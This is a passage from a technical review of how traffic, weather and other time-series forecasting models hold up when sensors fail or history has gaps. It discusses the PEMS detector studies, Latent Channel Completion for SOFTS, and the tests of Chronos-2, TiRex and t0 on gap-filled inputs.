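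Zhao and colleagues also argue that the rankings collapse so completely under regime changes and cascades that other weights in the window score could not reverse the collapse. This is plausible, but smaller faults or a target that sometimes follows the new regime could change the rankings much more than the weights could. The operators can be combined to test several faults in one window, which the paper leaves to future work.

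Publishing all the settings might lead developers to tune their models to the test. Zhao and colleagues answer that an evaluator can publish the fault types but keep some combinations of settings secret. This would protect against a model that has learned particular faults, but a model that limits every input to four standard deviations could still do well on almost any secret combination without being able to tell a fault from a real change.

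## Road traffic networks that lose detectors

Road authorities measure traffic mostly with loops of wire buried in the road. When a loop, its roadside cabinet or its data link fails, the detector can stop reporting for days. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) measure how many detectors a forecasting model can lose before its forecasts become unusable. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) measure how much failed detectors harm the forecasts for working ones, and propose a method to reduce that harm.

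### Detector failures in California

Both studies use five-minute records from California's freeways, where detector failures are common. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) found that only 60% of the state's sensors gave reliable readings on a typical day in 2005. Caltrans, the state's transport department, has published more recent figures for the three districts that supply the datasets PEMS04, PEMS08 and PEMS03. In the second quarter of 2025, 47.3% of loop detectors were out of service in District 04 (*District 04 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025), 50% in District 08 (*District 08 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025) and 19.8% in District 03 (*District 03 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025).

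These shares are probably higher than the share of detectors a forecaster loses after training. In District 4, 24% of the sensors never worked during the 27 months that Rajagopal and Varaiya studied, and nobody can train a model on a detector that has no readings. But most of the other sensors failed and recovered repeatedly, so all the detectors in a network rarely work at the same time.

### How the sparsity analysis removes detectors

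Hamad and colleagues use PEMS04, with 307 detectors, and PEMS08, with 170. Each detector records three quantities: flow (the number of passing vehicles), average speed, and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector). The models read one hour of data and forecast the next hour. There are four of them:

- DCRNN combines a recurrent network with a graph of the roads.
- D2STGNN also uses a graph, but learns how the links between detectors change over time.
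- Trafformer is a Transformer.
- Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model, which updates a compact internal state as it reads the data.

The researchers trained every model on complete data. At test time, they replaced all readings from a randomly chosen share of the detectors with zeros. The same detectors stayed at zero throughout the test, and they repeated the procedure with three random selections. Error is the MAE in standardised units, averaged over the three quantities, all 12 forecast steps and all detectors.

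| Dataset | Model | Clean MAE | MAE, 10% masked | Weighted ratio | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04 | D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 4.84 | about 4% |
| PEMS04 | Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 1.97 | about 11% |
| PEMS04 | DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 1.91 | about 6% |
| PEMS04 | Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 1.78 | about 4% |
| PEMS08 | D2STGNN | 0.158 | 0.391 | 2.40 | about 11% |
| PEMS08 | Mamba4Traffic | 0.164 | 0.316 | 2.03 | about 16% |
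| PEMS08 | DCRNN | 0.229 | 0.433 | 1.91 | about 9% |
| PEMS08 | Trafformer | 0.259 | 0.394 | 1.48 | about 12% |

D2STGNN is the most accurate model on PEMS04 when every detector works, but the least accurate once 10% of them stop reporting. Mamba4Traffic is almost as accurate on complete data and has the lowest error on both datasets with 10% of detectors out.

### The weighted degradation ratio

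The weighted ratio averages the degradation ratio over eight levels of masking, from 0% to 35% in steps of 5%. If $E(\rho)$ is the error with a share $\rho$ of the detectors masked, the score is

$$\bar{D} = \sum_{\rho} W(\rho)\,\frac{E(\rho)}{E(0)}, \qquad W(\rho) \propto e^{-20\rho^2}$$

The weights $W$ add up to 1 and shrink as more detectors are masked. The weighted average masked share is just under 11%, so for most models the score is close to the ordinary ratio at 10% masking.

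Hamad and colleagues justify the weights with a federal rule, which they take to mean that at most 10% of sensors are normally unavailable. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-Time System Management Information Program* (2010), requires 90% availability of the traffic information that a state publishes, not of its sensors, and states may use commercial data to comply. Given Caltrans' figures, much heavier losses seem to deserve more weight. At 50% masking, Mamba4Traffic and Trafformer are nearly tied on PEMS04 (0.949 and 0.951), while on PEMS08 Trafformer is far ahead of the next model, D2STGNN (0.642 compared with 0.921).

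Trafformer has the lowest weighted ratio on both datasets, but on PEMS04 this is mostly because its error on clean data is high. Masking 10% of the detectors adds 0.183 to its MAE and only 0.153 to Mamba4Traffic's. On PEMS08, masking adds the least error to Trafformer (0.135, compared with 0.152 for Mamba4Traffic).

### Breakdown points and the 10% criterion

Hamad and colleagues express the breakdown point as a share of masked detectors. They base its error limit on a 2008 guide to measuring traffic operations, in which 10% is a common upper bound on acceptable error for traffic volume and speed. They convert 10% of the average of each of three quantities into standard deviations and take the mean of the results, which gives a limit of 0.34 standard deviations for PEMS04 and 0.42 for PEMS08.

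Trafformer breaks down early on PEMS04 because of this limit. Its clean error is already 0.229, so even a small increase can exceed the limit, however low its ratio.

Averaging the three limits causes a more serious problem. The last column of the next table gives the range of clean errors across the four models on PEMS04, calculated by dividing each weighted error by its weighted ratio.

| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation | 10% of average, in standard deviations | Clean MAE |
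|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 209 vehicles | 157 vehicles | 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Occupancy | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.11 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Speed | 63.4 mph | 8.25 mph | 0.77 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

No model meets the 10% criterion for occupancy even with every detector working, and Trafformer also misses it for flow. The error limit for speed is extremely loose. If speeds followed a bell curve, a forecaster that always predicted the average speed would have an MAE of 0.80, barely above the limit of 0.77. Speed accounts for about three quarters of the combined limit, so a model can meet that limit even when its flow and occupancy forecasts fail their own. A traffic manager would need a separate breakdown point for each quantity.

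The choice of 10% also affects the ranking. The federal rule that Hamad and colleagues cite for availability allows errors of up to 15%. With that limit, Trafformer overtakes Mamba4Traffic on PEMS08. Interpolated from the published errors, its breakdown point rises from about 12% to 49%, while Mamba4Traffic's rises from 16% to 30%. On PEMS04, Mamba4Traffic stays first, at about 22%.

### False readings and lost information

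Filling missing readings with zeros gives the model extreme inputs, especially for speed. Speed in PEMS04 has a mean of 63.44 mph and a standard deviation of 8.25 mph, so a zero is about 7.7 standard deviations below the mean. In PEMS08 it is 9.7 below. The lowest speed recorded in either dataset is 3 mph. Zero speed is also inconsistent with zero occupancy, because standing traffic would give a high occupancy and zero occupancy means an empty road, so a simple check could catch such readings.

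Hamad and colleagues chose zeros because many outages appear as false zeros in the PEMS records. This is a reasonable test, but it mixes the effect of false readings with the effect of lost information. The results with every detector masked help separate the two. A forecaster with no information could still predict the training average, which would give an MAE of at most about 1. On PEMS04 with all detectors masked, the MAE is 4.10 for D2STGNN and 1.72 for Mamba4Traffic. Lost information cannot explain errors above 1, so the false zeros must be distorting the forecasts.

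The same comparison weakens Hamad and colleagues' recommendation of Trafformer for severe losses. They recommend it because it has the lowest error on PEMS04 from 60% masking upwards, but its MAE there is at least 1.06, so predicting the average would be at least as good. The recommendation is sounder on PEMS08, where Trafformer's MAE stays below 1 even with every detector masked.

They leave filling gaps with the average or the last reading to later work. Carrying the last reading forward removed nearly all the damage from scattered gaps in Gupta's plasma data, but a detector that has reported nothing for the whole hour has no recent reading to use.

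### Errors at dead and working detectors

The scores average errors across dead and working detectors. A rise could therefore mean only that the model cannot forecast traffic at a dead detector, which is expected, or that the dead detector has also made forecasts at working detectors worse.

The published averages roughly indicate which is happening. If every dead detector had the error measured when the whole network is dark, and every working one kept its clean error, the average error would rise linearly with the share of detectors masked. Mamba4Traffic follows this line closely on PEMS04. The line predicts errors of 0.322 at 10% masked and 0.944 at 50%, and the measured errors are 0.320 and 0.949. This is consistent with dead detectors barely affecting the forecasts for working ones. In that case, more than half of the average error at 10% masked would come from the dead detectors.

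With 30% of detectors masked, D2STGNN's error on PEMS04 is 2.18, far above the 1.34 predicted from its line. Its forecasts for working detectors have probably worsened too, although its forecasts for dead detectors might also be worse when some neighbours still report than when none do. Reporting errors separately for working and dead detectors would show how much each group contributes.

### Whether accurate models are more fragile

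Hamad and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The correlation between clean error and the weighted ratio is −0.643 on PEMS04 and −0.659 on PEMS08, so models with lower clean errors tend to degrade more. But each correlation rests on four models. If clean error and the ratio were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as −0.643, in either direction, would appear by chance about 36% of the time. As in TS-Fault, dividing by clean error also pushes the correlation in the negative direction.

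On PEMS04, the pattern depends mostly on D2STGNN. Mamba4Traffic is nearly as accurate as D2STGNN on complete data, and its ratio is close to DCRNN's. D2STGNN also fails in an unusual way on PEMS04. With 10% of detectors masked, its error rises from 0.43 at the first forecast step to 1.10 at the last, with jumps after every third step. On PEMS08, its error falls slightly over the same steps. Hamad and colleagues do not explain the difference.

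The tests used one trained copy of each model, and the three repetitions changed only which detectors were masked. In SensorFault-Bench, retraining PatchTST with another random seed more than doubled its worst ratio, so D2STGNN's collapse might come from the particular copy tested rather than from the model's design.

For networks expected to lose 10% to 20% of their detectors, Hamad and colleagues recommend Mamba4Traffic, which five of the six authors had developed earlier. The measurements support this recommendation at 10%. At 20%, Trafformer matches Mamba4Traffic on PEMS08, and every model is past its breakdown point on both datasets.

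### How a dead detector spoils forecasts for healthy ones

Shabanpour and colleagues measure forecast error only on detectors that never fail. Before training, they randomly choose half of each network's detectors for this evaluation, and all failures come from the other half. They argue that an operator cannot check or act on a forecast for a failed detector. That is debatable, since drivers still want to know about traffic there, but the design isolates the harm that failures do to forecasts for working detectors.

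Their channel-coupled forecaster is SOFTS, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SOFTS*. The datasets here contain only flow, so each detector is one channel. A failure spreads through SOFTS as follows:

1. The monitoring system fills the dead detector's eight-hour input window with that detector's training average, which is zero in standardised units.
2. SOFTS converts each detector's window into a list of numbers, its embedding, by multiplying the readings by learned weights and adding a fixed term. If every reading is zero, only the fixed term remains. A dead detector therefore gets the same embedding at rush hour as at night.
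3. SOFTS pools the embeddings of all detectors into one shared representation, the core, which describes the state of the whole network.
4. It attaches the core to every detector's own embedding and makes each forecast from the two together. The false embedding thus reaches detectors whose own readings are correct.

In a simplified example, four detectors all report traffic two standard deviations above average, the core is their mean, and each forecast is half the detector's own level plus half the core. With all four working, the core and each forecast are 2. If two detectors fail and the system fills their readings with zeros, the core falls to 1 and the forecast for each healthy detector falls to 1.5, although its own data have not changed. SOFTS gives larger values more weight when pooling, but the false embeddings enter the pool in the same way.

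Han and colleagues showed that the same connection can also let healthy detectors help a faulty neighbour. They added noise to one of the 358 detectors in PEMS03 and found that error rose sharply for the channel-independent PatchTST but much less for SOFTS. PatchTST's extra error can only have come from the noisy detector. Shabanpour and colleagues measure the harm that faulty detectors do to healthy ones, with up to half of the network's detectors missing.

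### Losing the advantage of coupling

The main tests use PatchTST as the reference because failures at other detectors cannot change its forecasts for the evaluation detectors. The table shows how far each coupled model's MSE is below PatchTST's, as a percentage. A negative number means that coupling made the forecasts worse.

| Network | Share of detectors dark | SOFTS | SOFTS with Latent Channel Completion |
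|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | none | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| PEMS03 | 40% | 8.6 | 42.9 |
| PEMS03 | 50% | −7.4 | 42.0 |
| PEMS04 | none | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| PEMS04 | 40% | 45.6 | 63.9 |
| PEMS04 | 50% | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| PEMS08 | none | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| PEMS08 | 40% | 30.2 | 42.9 |
| PEMS08 | 50% | 29.1 | 49.0 |

These percentages imply degradation ratios for SOFTS of 1.88 on PEMS03, 1.73 on PEMS04 and 1.17 on PEMS08 when half the detectors fail. The ratios were measured on detectors with intact data, and the missing values were filled by a much milder rule than zero speed, so they are clear evidence that failed detectors also worsen forecasts for working ones.

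Whether SOFTS falls behind PatchTST depends on how strong the reference is. In Han and colleagues' figures for PEMS04, SOFTS is only 30% ahead of PatchTST, averaged over four horizons and all detectors. If the true lead were that small, SOFTS would also be about 21% worse than PatchTST on PEMS04, given the same ratio of 1.73.

The main results are for forecasts four hours ahead, but the researchers also tested shorter horizons on PEMS03. With half the detectors giving no data, SOFTS was 8.6% worse than PatchTST at one hour ahead and 3.3% better at two hours.

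### How Latent Channel Completion works

Latent Channel Completion predicts the missing embedding instead of the missing readings. The pooling step uses only embeddings, so the method does not need to reconstruct eight hours of traffic readings.

When the monitoring system flags a detector as offline, the model replaces its embedding with a learned "unknown" marker. An added network, built like SOFTS's pooling step, then estimates the missing embedding from the working detectors. This estimate goes into the pool in place of the false embedding, and the embeddings of the working detectors do not change.

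To train this network, the researchers hide each detector with a probability of 30% and compare the estimated embedding $\hat{h}_c$ with the real one $h_c$. The completion loss is the average squared distance over the set $M$ of hidden detectors:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{c \in M} \lVert \hat{h}_c - h_c \rVert^2$$

The model could make this task easy by giving every detector the same embedding, which would be useless for forecasting. To discourage this, the training procedure treats $h_c$ as a fixed target, so the model cannot reduce the loss by changing the target. The JEPA model for energy forecasts uses the same principle, but it predicts hidden stretches of time instead of hidden detectors.

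In each training step, the model also makes two forecasts, one from the real embeddings and one with the hidden embeddings filled in. The total loss is the sum of both forecast errors and 0.1 times the completion loss. When every detector works, the model skips the completion step, and training on the real embeddings keeps its forecasts accurate.

When half of the detectors are lost, the completed model keeps almost its full advantage on PEMS03 and PEMS04. On PEMS08 its advantage grows from 40.2% to 49.0%, so its error fell by about 15% after the loss. Shabanpour and colleagues do not explain this gain. The estimated embeddings may be less noisy than the real ones. If so, the model's ordinary forecasts on PEMS08 could be better, and an operator would improve them by treating working detectors as if they had failed.

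### Ridge imputation and the effect of training

A simpler fix is to estimate the missing readings and pass them to the unmodified SOFTS. Shabanpour and colleagues estimate each detector's readings from those of the other detectors, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights.

To test how much of the benefit comes from completion itself, they also withhold the list of failed detectors from the same trained model, which then pools the false embeddings as SOFTS does. With half the detectors failed, this raises the error by 33.4% on PEMS03, 37.6% on PEMS04 and 31.1% on PEMS08. They conclude that the effect comes from completion rather than masked training.

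The conclusion is more mixed when all the results are put on the scale of the previous table. The two middle rows here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method, with half the network dark | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFTS, filled with averages | −7.4 | 35.8 | 29.1 |
| SOFTS, ridge repair | about 34 | about 49 | no figure |
| Trained for completion, list withheld | about 23 | about 50 | about 33 |
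| Trained for completion, list supplied | 42.0 | 63.6 | 49.0 |

Training with hidden detectors appears to provide about 60% of the total gain on PEMS03, half on PEMS04 and a fifth on PEMS08, even when the model receives no list of failures. The best result still requires completion, but a road authority without a reliable list of failures could gain a good deal from the training alone.

Ridge regression is also a stronger competitor than its place in the study suggests, since it recovers about four fifths of the accuracy SOFTS lost on PEMS03. Completion lowers the error by a further 13.9% there and by 28.6% on PEMS04. Shabanpour and colleagues attribute the difference to embeddings being easier to estimate.

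Part of the reason may be that the regression was fitted once, with all the other detectors as inputs. When half the detectors are out, many of those inputs are presumably substitute values too, and the regression was not trained for that. Completion was, because its training hid some of the detectors. Refitting the regression on the working detectors alone would make the comparison fairer.

Completion adds about 1.3 million parameters to a model of 3.75 million, and forecasts take 9% to 69% longer than with the ridge repair. The increase is only a few milliseconds, which hardly matters on a five-minute forecasting cycle.

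### Networks with little to gain

Coupling helps much less on two other datasets. On Electricity, the coupled model's error is 4.4% below PatchTST's with every sensor working, and completion makes no measurable difference when half of them fail. On a 358-sensor subset of Traffic, where gaps were the worst fault for most models in SensorFault-Bench, the advantage is 0.7%.

Shabanpour and colleagues suggest that an operator compare a coupled model with an independent one on complete data, and use the independent model if it is nearly as accurate. This is sensible advice, because failures elsewhere in the network do not affect the independent model.

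Their explanation, that a model which gains little from coupling has little to lose, is less convincing. On Traffic, withholding the list of failures still raised the error by 7.1%, which would leave the coupled model about 5% worse than PatchTST. The gain from coupling does not predict the loss among the highway networks either. PEMS04 gains the most from coupling on complete data, but PEMS03 loses almost twice as many percentage points. Accuracy on complete data can therefore help identify networks where coupling is not worth the risk, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the risk is.

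### Outages outside the test

Completion only works for detectors that have been declared faulty, so it cannot help when a detector sticks at a plausible value and is not declared. According to Rajagopal and Varaiya, California's system checked for stuck and implausibly high readings once a day, at midnight. A detector that stuck in the morning could therefore feed false values into the shared representation until the next day. If a healthy detector is wrongly declared faulty, the model discards good data.

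The main tests also assume that a detector reports no data for the whole eight-hour window. When a detector fails partway through, completion still does not use the readings from before the failure. Completion's advantage over carrying the last reading forward shrinks from 47% when the whole window is missing to 9.4% when only a quarter is missing. For shorter outages, the simpler method may well be as good.

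Both studies choose failed detectors at random, so most failed detectors still have working neighbours. Real failures often come in groups. Rajagopal and Varaiya describe roadside controllers that serve several detectors, and communication lines that serve up to 20 controllers. One broken line can cut off data from a whole stretch of freeway, including the neighbours that completion and ridge regression probably rely on most.

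*Learning Higher-Order Interactions from Incomplete Spatiotemporal Data with Mixtures of Hypergraph Laplacians* (2026) tests this kind of outage, but for filling in missing speeds rather than forecasting. Its method, MoHL, estimates a detector's speed from overlapping groups that can include detectors on other freeways. On five corridors where all detector data was missing, 73% to 82% of the congestion it reconstructed was real. Distant detectors can therefore replace some of the lost information, but nobody has yet shown that Latent Channel Completion can use them this way.

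The reported values are averages over two training runs, too few to judge small differences. On PEMS03 with no failures, for example, the completed model's lead over plain SOFTS is 3.2% in the comparison with ridge regression but less than 0.5% in the main results. Chance is much less likely to explain the large losses of the unmodified model. Shabanpour and colleagues propose using outage logs next, because real failures may coincide with the traffic conditions hardest to forecast.

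## Gaps in the history given to pretrained forecasters

Operators who want to use Latent Channel Completion have to train it on their own road network. Pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-2 don't need this training, and their input format can mark missing values. A September 2026 evaluation by the developers of t0, a new pretrained forecaster, measured how much accuracy three of these models lose when up to three quarters of the history is missing.

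### How a forecaster reads a gap

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model standardises each series using the mean and standard deviation of the observed readings only. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which barely changes small values and compresses large ones. Next it puts a zero in every gap and adds a mask, a second series with a 1 for each observed reading and a 0 for each missing one. Finally it cuts the series into patches, and a small network turns each patch's readings, time positions and mask into one vector.

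Suppose a patch from the weather station contains 10 °C, a gap, 15 °C and 20 °C, and these are the only readings. Their mean is 15 °C and their standard deviation about 4.1 °C, so the model receives −1.03, 0, 0 and 1.03 with the mask 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the mask distinguishes the gap from the real reading of 15 °C. If the gap had been counted as 0 °C, the mean would have fallen to 11.25 °C and every standardised reading would have been wrong.

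Chronos-2 represents the future in the same way, as zeros with a mask of 0, so a gap looks like a stretch still to be forecast. Training for TiRex, a recurrent model that Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TiRex*, blanks runs of whole patches, and the model has to forecast past them. *Timestral* (2026) explains that blanking a run of $r$ patches after a visible one trains a model to forecast up to $r+1$ patches ahead. The t0 models are also trained this way, with up to 512 readings blanked in a row.

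Gaps also have to keep their place in the sequence so that the readings around them keep their correct times. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes a model that leaves missing values in position but excludes them from the training error. t0 also excludes them from the training error.

### Scoring a whole distribution

These models forecast several quantiles for each future step instead of one value. The true value should fall below the 0.9 quantile 90% of the time. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of the whole distribution. If $\hat{y}_q$ is the forecast for quantile $q$ and $y$ is the true value, then

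$$\text{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \rho_q(y-\hat{y}_q)\,dq, \qquad \rho_q(u) = \begin{cases} q\,u & u \ge 0\\ (q-1)\,u & u<0\end{cases}$$

For the 0.9 quantile, each degree by which the truth exceeds the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as each degree by which it falls short. If all the quantiles are equal, the CRPS is the absolute error. Benchmarks approximate the CRPS integral with a few quantiles, usually nine.

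Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a forecast interval. The interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain 80% of the true values. Suppose the true temperatures on five days are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, and two forecasters both give a median of 20 °C every day. One gives an 80% interval from 17 to 23 °C, and the other gives one from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. The table uses the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles.

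| | MAE of the median | CRPS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide interval | 1.2 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Narrow interval | 1.2 | 1.0 | 20% |

The point errors are identical and the CRPS differs by a quarter, but the narrow interval excludes the true value on four days out of five.

### The t0 experiment

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) compared t0-alpha, the smaller of its two released models, with Chronos-2 and TiRex on 12 datasets from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, using one forecast length for each dataset. The datasets include electricity, solar power, cloud servers, road traffic, weather, restaurants, car parts and COVID deaths, with readings at intervals from 15 minutes to a month.

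Between 10% and 75% of the readings in the input window were removed, either at scattered points or in contiguous blocks that imitate sensor outages. Both patterns removed the same number of readings, and the same readings were missing for every model. The table gives each model's CRPS on the history with gaps divided by its CRPS on the unmodified history, as a geometric mean over the 12 datasets.

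| Pattern | Model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

All three models tolerate declared gaps fairly well on average. Dividing by clean error probably doesn't distort this comparison much, because the models' clean scores on the full benchmark are within 2% of each other. The developers of t0 ran the test, but t0 came last in six of the eight comparisons, so there is little reason to suspect bias in its favor.

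The "unmodified" histories in one dataset already have gaps, and those in another, monthly sales of car parts, are intermittent. Meyer and colleagues don't report how long the blocks are or how often one reaches the end of the window, where a gap can harm the forecast most.

### Why scattered gaps cost more than blocks

Scattered gaps did more damage than blocks for every model at every rate, which Meyer and colleagues had not expected. Scattered gaps normally remove less information, but the researchers attribute the result to how many more patches these gaps affect. Blocks leave most patches intact, but with 10% of readings missing at random, the chance that a patch of 32 readings is complete is $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%.

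The way the error grows supports this explanation. Removing 10% of values at scattered points raises t0-alpha's error by 12%. Removing another 15%, when nearly every patch already has a gap, adds only about 6 percentage points. Training on long blanked runs may also make blocks easier for t0-alpha and TiRex to handle, but it can't be the whole reason, because Chronos-2 is trained differently and shows the same pattern.

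If patches are the problem, filling short gaps before the forecast might help, as it did with Gupta's plasma data, even though the filled input no longer shows where the gaps were. Meyer and colleagues didn't compare the mask with any fill rule.

### What the average over datasets hides

Forecasts on the COVID deaths dataset worsened far more than average. When 75% of the readings were removed at random, CRPS rose 6.5-fold for t0-alpha, 5.7-fold for TiRex and 4.4-fold for Chronos-2. On high-frequency operational series, CRPS barely changed for any model.

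The geometric mean limits the effect of one extreme ratio, but it also makes that ratio hard to notice. Without the COVID deaths dataset, the average loss at this rate would fall from 56% to about 37% for t0-alpha, from 50% to 33% for TiRex and from 27% to 13% for Chronos-2. That one dataset accounts for about half of Chronos-2's average loss. For t0-alpha, the arithmetic mean of the 12 ratios would be at least 1.80, compared with the 1.56 in the table.

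Meyer and colleagues attribute the COVID result to the short history. The series has 182 daily values, and removing 75% of them leaves about 45, which they consider too few to base a forecast on. But in another test, t0-alpha forecast this dataset 22% better from its last 64 values than from all 182, so a short history is no handicap here if it is recent and complete. The damage probably comes from losing recent values while the death counts were changing quickly. With 75% missing at random, the newest available value is on average three days older than it would otherwise be.

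Frequent readings of a regular process contain much more repetition. A thousand hourly readings cover about six weeks, so even after a 75% loss the model has around ten readings for each hour of the day. But shortening the history harms forecasts of hourly series more than forecasts of slower ones. When t0-alpha was given only the latest 64 readings, its error rose by 42% on hourly data but by 3.7% on daily and slower data, because 64 hours contain fewer than three daily cycles, while 64 days contain nine weeks. An operator therefore can't judge the risk from the share of missing readings alone.

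### Chronos-2 with and without help from other series

Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from being set up in the benchmark to forecast all the series in a dataset jointly, which lets it use readings in one series to compensate for gaps in another. t0-alpha was set up to forecast each series from its own past, and TiRex can only work that way. Joint forecasting would help much less if an outage removed the same hours from every series.

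In *TS-ICL*, Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia (2026) tested Chronos-2 on one series at a time and found larger losses. They used 100 tasks from another benchmark, fev-bench, and scored point forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the MAE of a simple seasonal forecast on past data. TS-ICL is their own model.

| Missing | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
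| Chronos-2 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 2.44 | 2.54 | 3.97 |
| TS-ICL | 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 3.63 |

By the time 70% of the history was missing, Chronos-2 was no better than a seasonal forecast made from the complete history, which scored 2.48. With 50% missing, Chronos-2's error rose by 50%, compared with 18% for scattered gaps in the t0 experiment.

Joint forecasting is only one possible reason for the difference. The tasks and the score also differ, and Le Naour and colleagues averaged the errors arithmetically, which gives difficult tasks the most weight. If one task's MASE stays at 0.5 while another's rises from 5 to 10, the arithmetic mean rises by 91%, but the geometric mean rises by 41%. Running Chronos-2 one series at a time on t0's 12 datasets would show how much the other series contribute.

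TS-ICL reads each observation as a time and a value rather than grouping observations into patches, so missing readings are left out of the input. Its performance drops by only 4% when 30% of readings are missing, which fits the view that patches make gaps more harmful. But it was also trained to fill in scattered and contiguous gaps, which could explain the result equally well.

### Declared gaps and silent faults

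Pretrained forecasters can tolerate declared gaps and still be fragile to sensor faults. A stuck sensor raised Chronos-2's error on Traffic by 91%, and TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the highest degradation ratios in TS-Fault. The mask excludes declared gaps from the mean and standard deviation. A stuck or shifted reading has a mask of 1, which marks it as observed, so it distorts both statistics and, as with RevIN, the forecast too. The inverse hyperbolic sine doesn't prevent this because the model applies it after computing the mean.

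Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models also rely on strong assumptions of smoothness and regular cycles, which the faults in TS-Fault violate. If so, the same assumptions could help a model bridge a gap, because a gap contains no false readings that conflict with them.

The sizes of the losses are hard to compare because the metrics and models differ. The 91% is a rise in squared error, equivalent to about 38% in root mean squared error, while CRPS is not squared. TS-Fault cites the original Chronos from 2024, and the t0 experiment used the first TiRex. The newer *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) can forecast several series jointly, so it might handle gaps differently.

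*EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, because it also tested Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval and measured relative CRPS. It added silent faults to the history, either Gaussian noise of up to 0.8 standard deviations or sudden impulses. Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 degraded rapidly as the noise increased. However, the paper was promoting its own model, which was less sensitive. Noise and gaps also have no common scale of severity. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would use the same gap twice, once masked and once filled with ordinary-looking values and left unmarked.

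### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can become overconfident even if its point error stays the same. Suppose the temperature changes each hour by an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$. The best forecast for the next hour is the latest reading, and its error has variance $\sigma^2$. If the last three readings are missing, the best forecast is still the latest available reading, but four hourly changes give its error variance $4\sigma^2$, so the interval should be twice as wide.

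A forecaster with a mask can make that adjustment. If someone fills the gap with the last reading and leaves it unmarked, a forecaster that treats the filled values as real readings gives the same point forecast, but its interval is half as wide as it should be. If the changes are normally distributed, its 80% interval contains the true value only about 48% of the time.

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured the interval coverage of pretrained forecasters on histories with gaps or faults. The relative CRPS in the t0 experiment can't replace such a measurement. Chronos-2's ratio of 1.27 could come from intervals that are too narrow around equally good medians, much as in the five-day example, or from errors and interval widths that both grow by 27%, which would leave coverage unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem on clean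 glucose data, where a score closely related to CRPS mostly followed point error and wrongly ranked the classical ARIMA method as the best calibrated.

Meyer and colleagues did measure coverage on clean histories from the same 12 datasets. The 80% intervals contained 79.8% of the true values for t0-alpha, 79.4% for TiRex and 74.4% for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 therefore had the least reliable 80% intervals when no readings were missing, although it tolerated gaps best. In an extended version of the *Chronos-2* paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report that the model had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons, but for 90%, 95% and 98% intervals. Both results can be right, since Chronos-2's 98% intervals contained 97.5% of the true values in Meyer and colleagues' test.

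*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) gives more evidence that good point forecasts can come with poor intervals. On Polish electricity data, the pretrained models TiRex and Sundial had almost the same percentage error 12 hours ahead, between 3.92% and 3.95%. In forecasts 24 hours ahead, Sundial's 80% intervals contained only about 35% of the true values, while TiRex's coverage was within four percentage points of 80%.

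Their most dramatic result has weaker support. For traffic counts 1,800 seconds ahead, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained about 7% of the values and Moirai 2.0's about 24%, but the record is only long enough for two forecast windows of this length. Adler and colleagues found both models generally well calibrated up to 64 steps ahead. They explain that TimesFM's intervals may fail over longer horizons because the model adds its own central forecasts to the history as if they were observations. This discards the forecasts' uncertainty, just as an unmarked fill discards the uncertainty of a filled-in value.

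Michael and colleagues also varied the length of the history. When they shortened the Polish electricity data from 624 hours to 120, Chronos-2's coverage went from 4 to 17 percentage points off target, and its percentage error rose from 4.4% to 6.7%. Both the intervals and the point forecasts therefore got worse, but the shorter history left out only the oldest readings and had no gaps. The researchers leave tests with missing data to future work.

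## Electricity price and solar forecasts whose outside inputs fail

Tomorrow's electricity price depends on tomorrow's demand, and tomorrow's solar output depends on the clouds. Records of past prices and output contain neither, so forecasters add covariates, which are helpful inputs other than the quantity being forecast, such as forecasts of the weather or of electricity demand (load).

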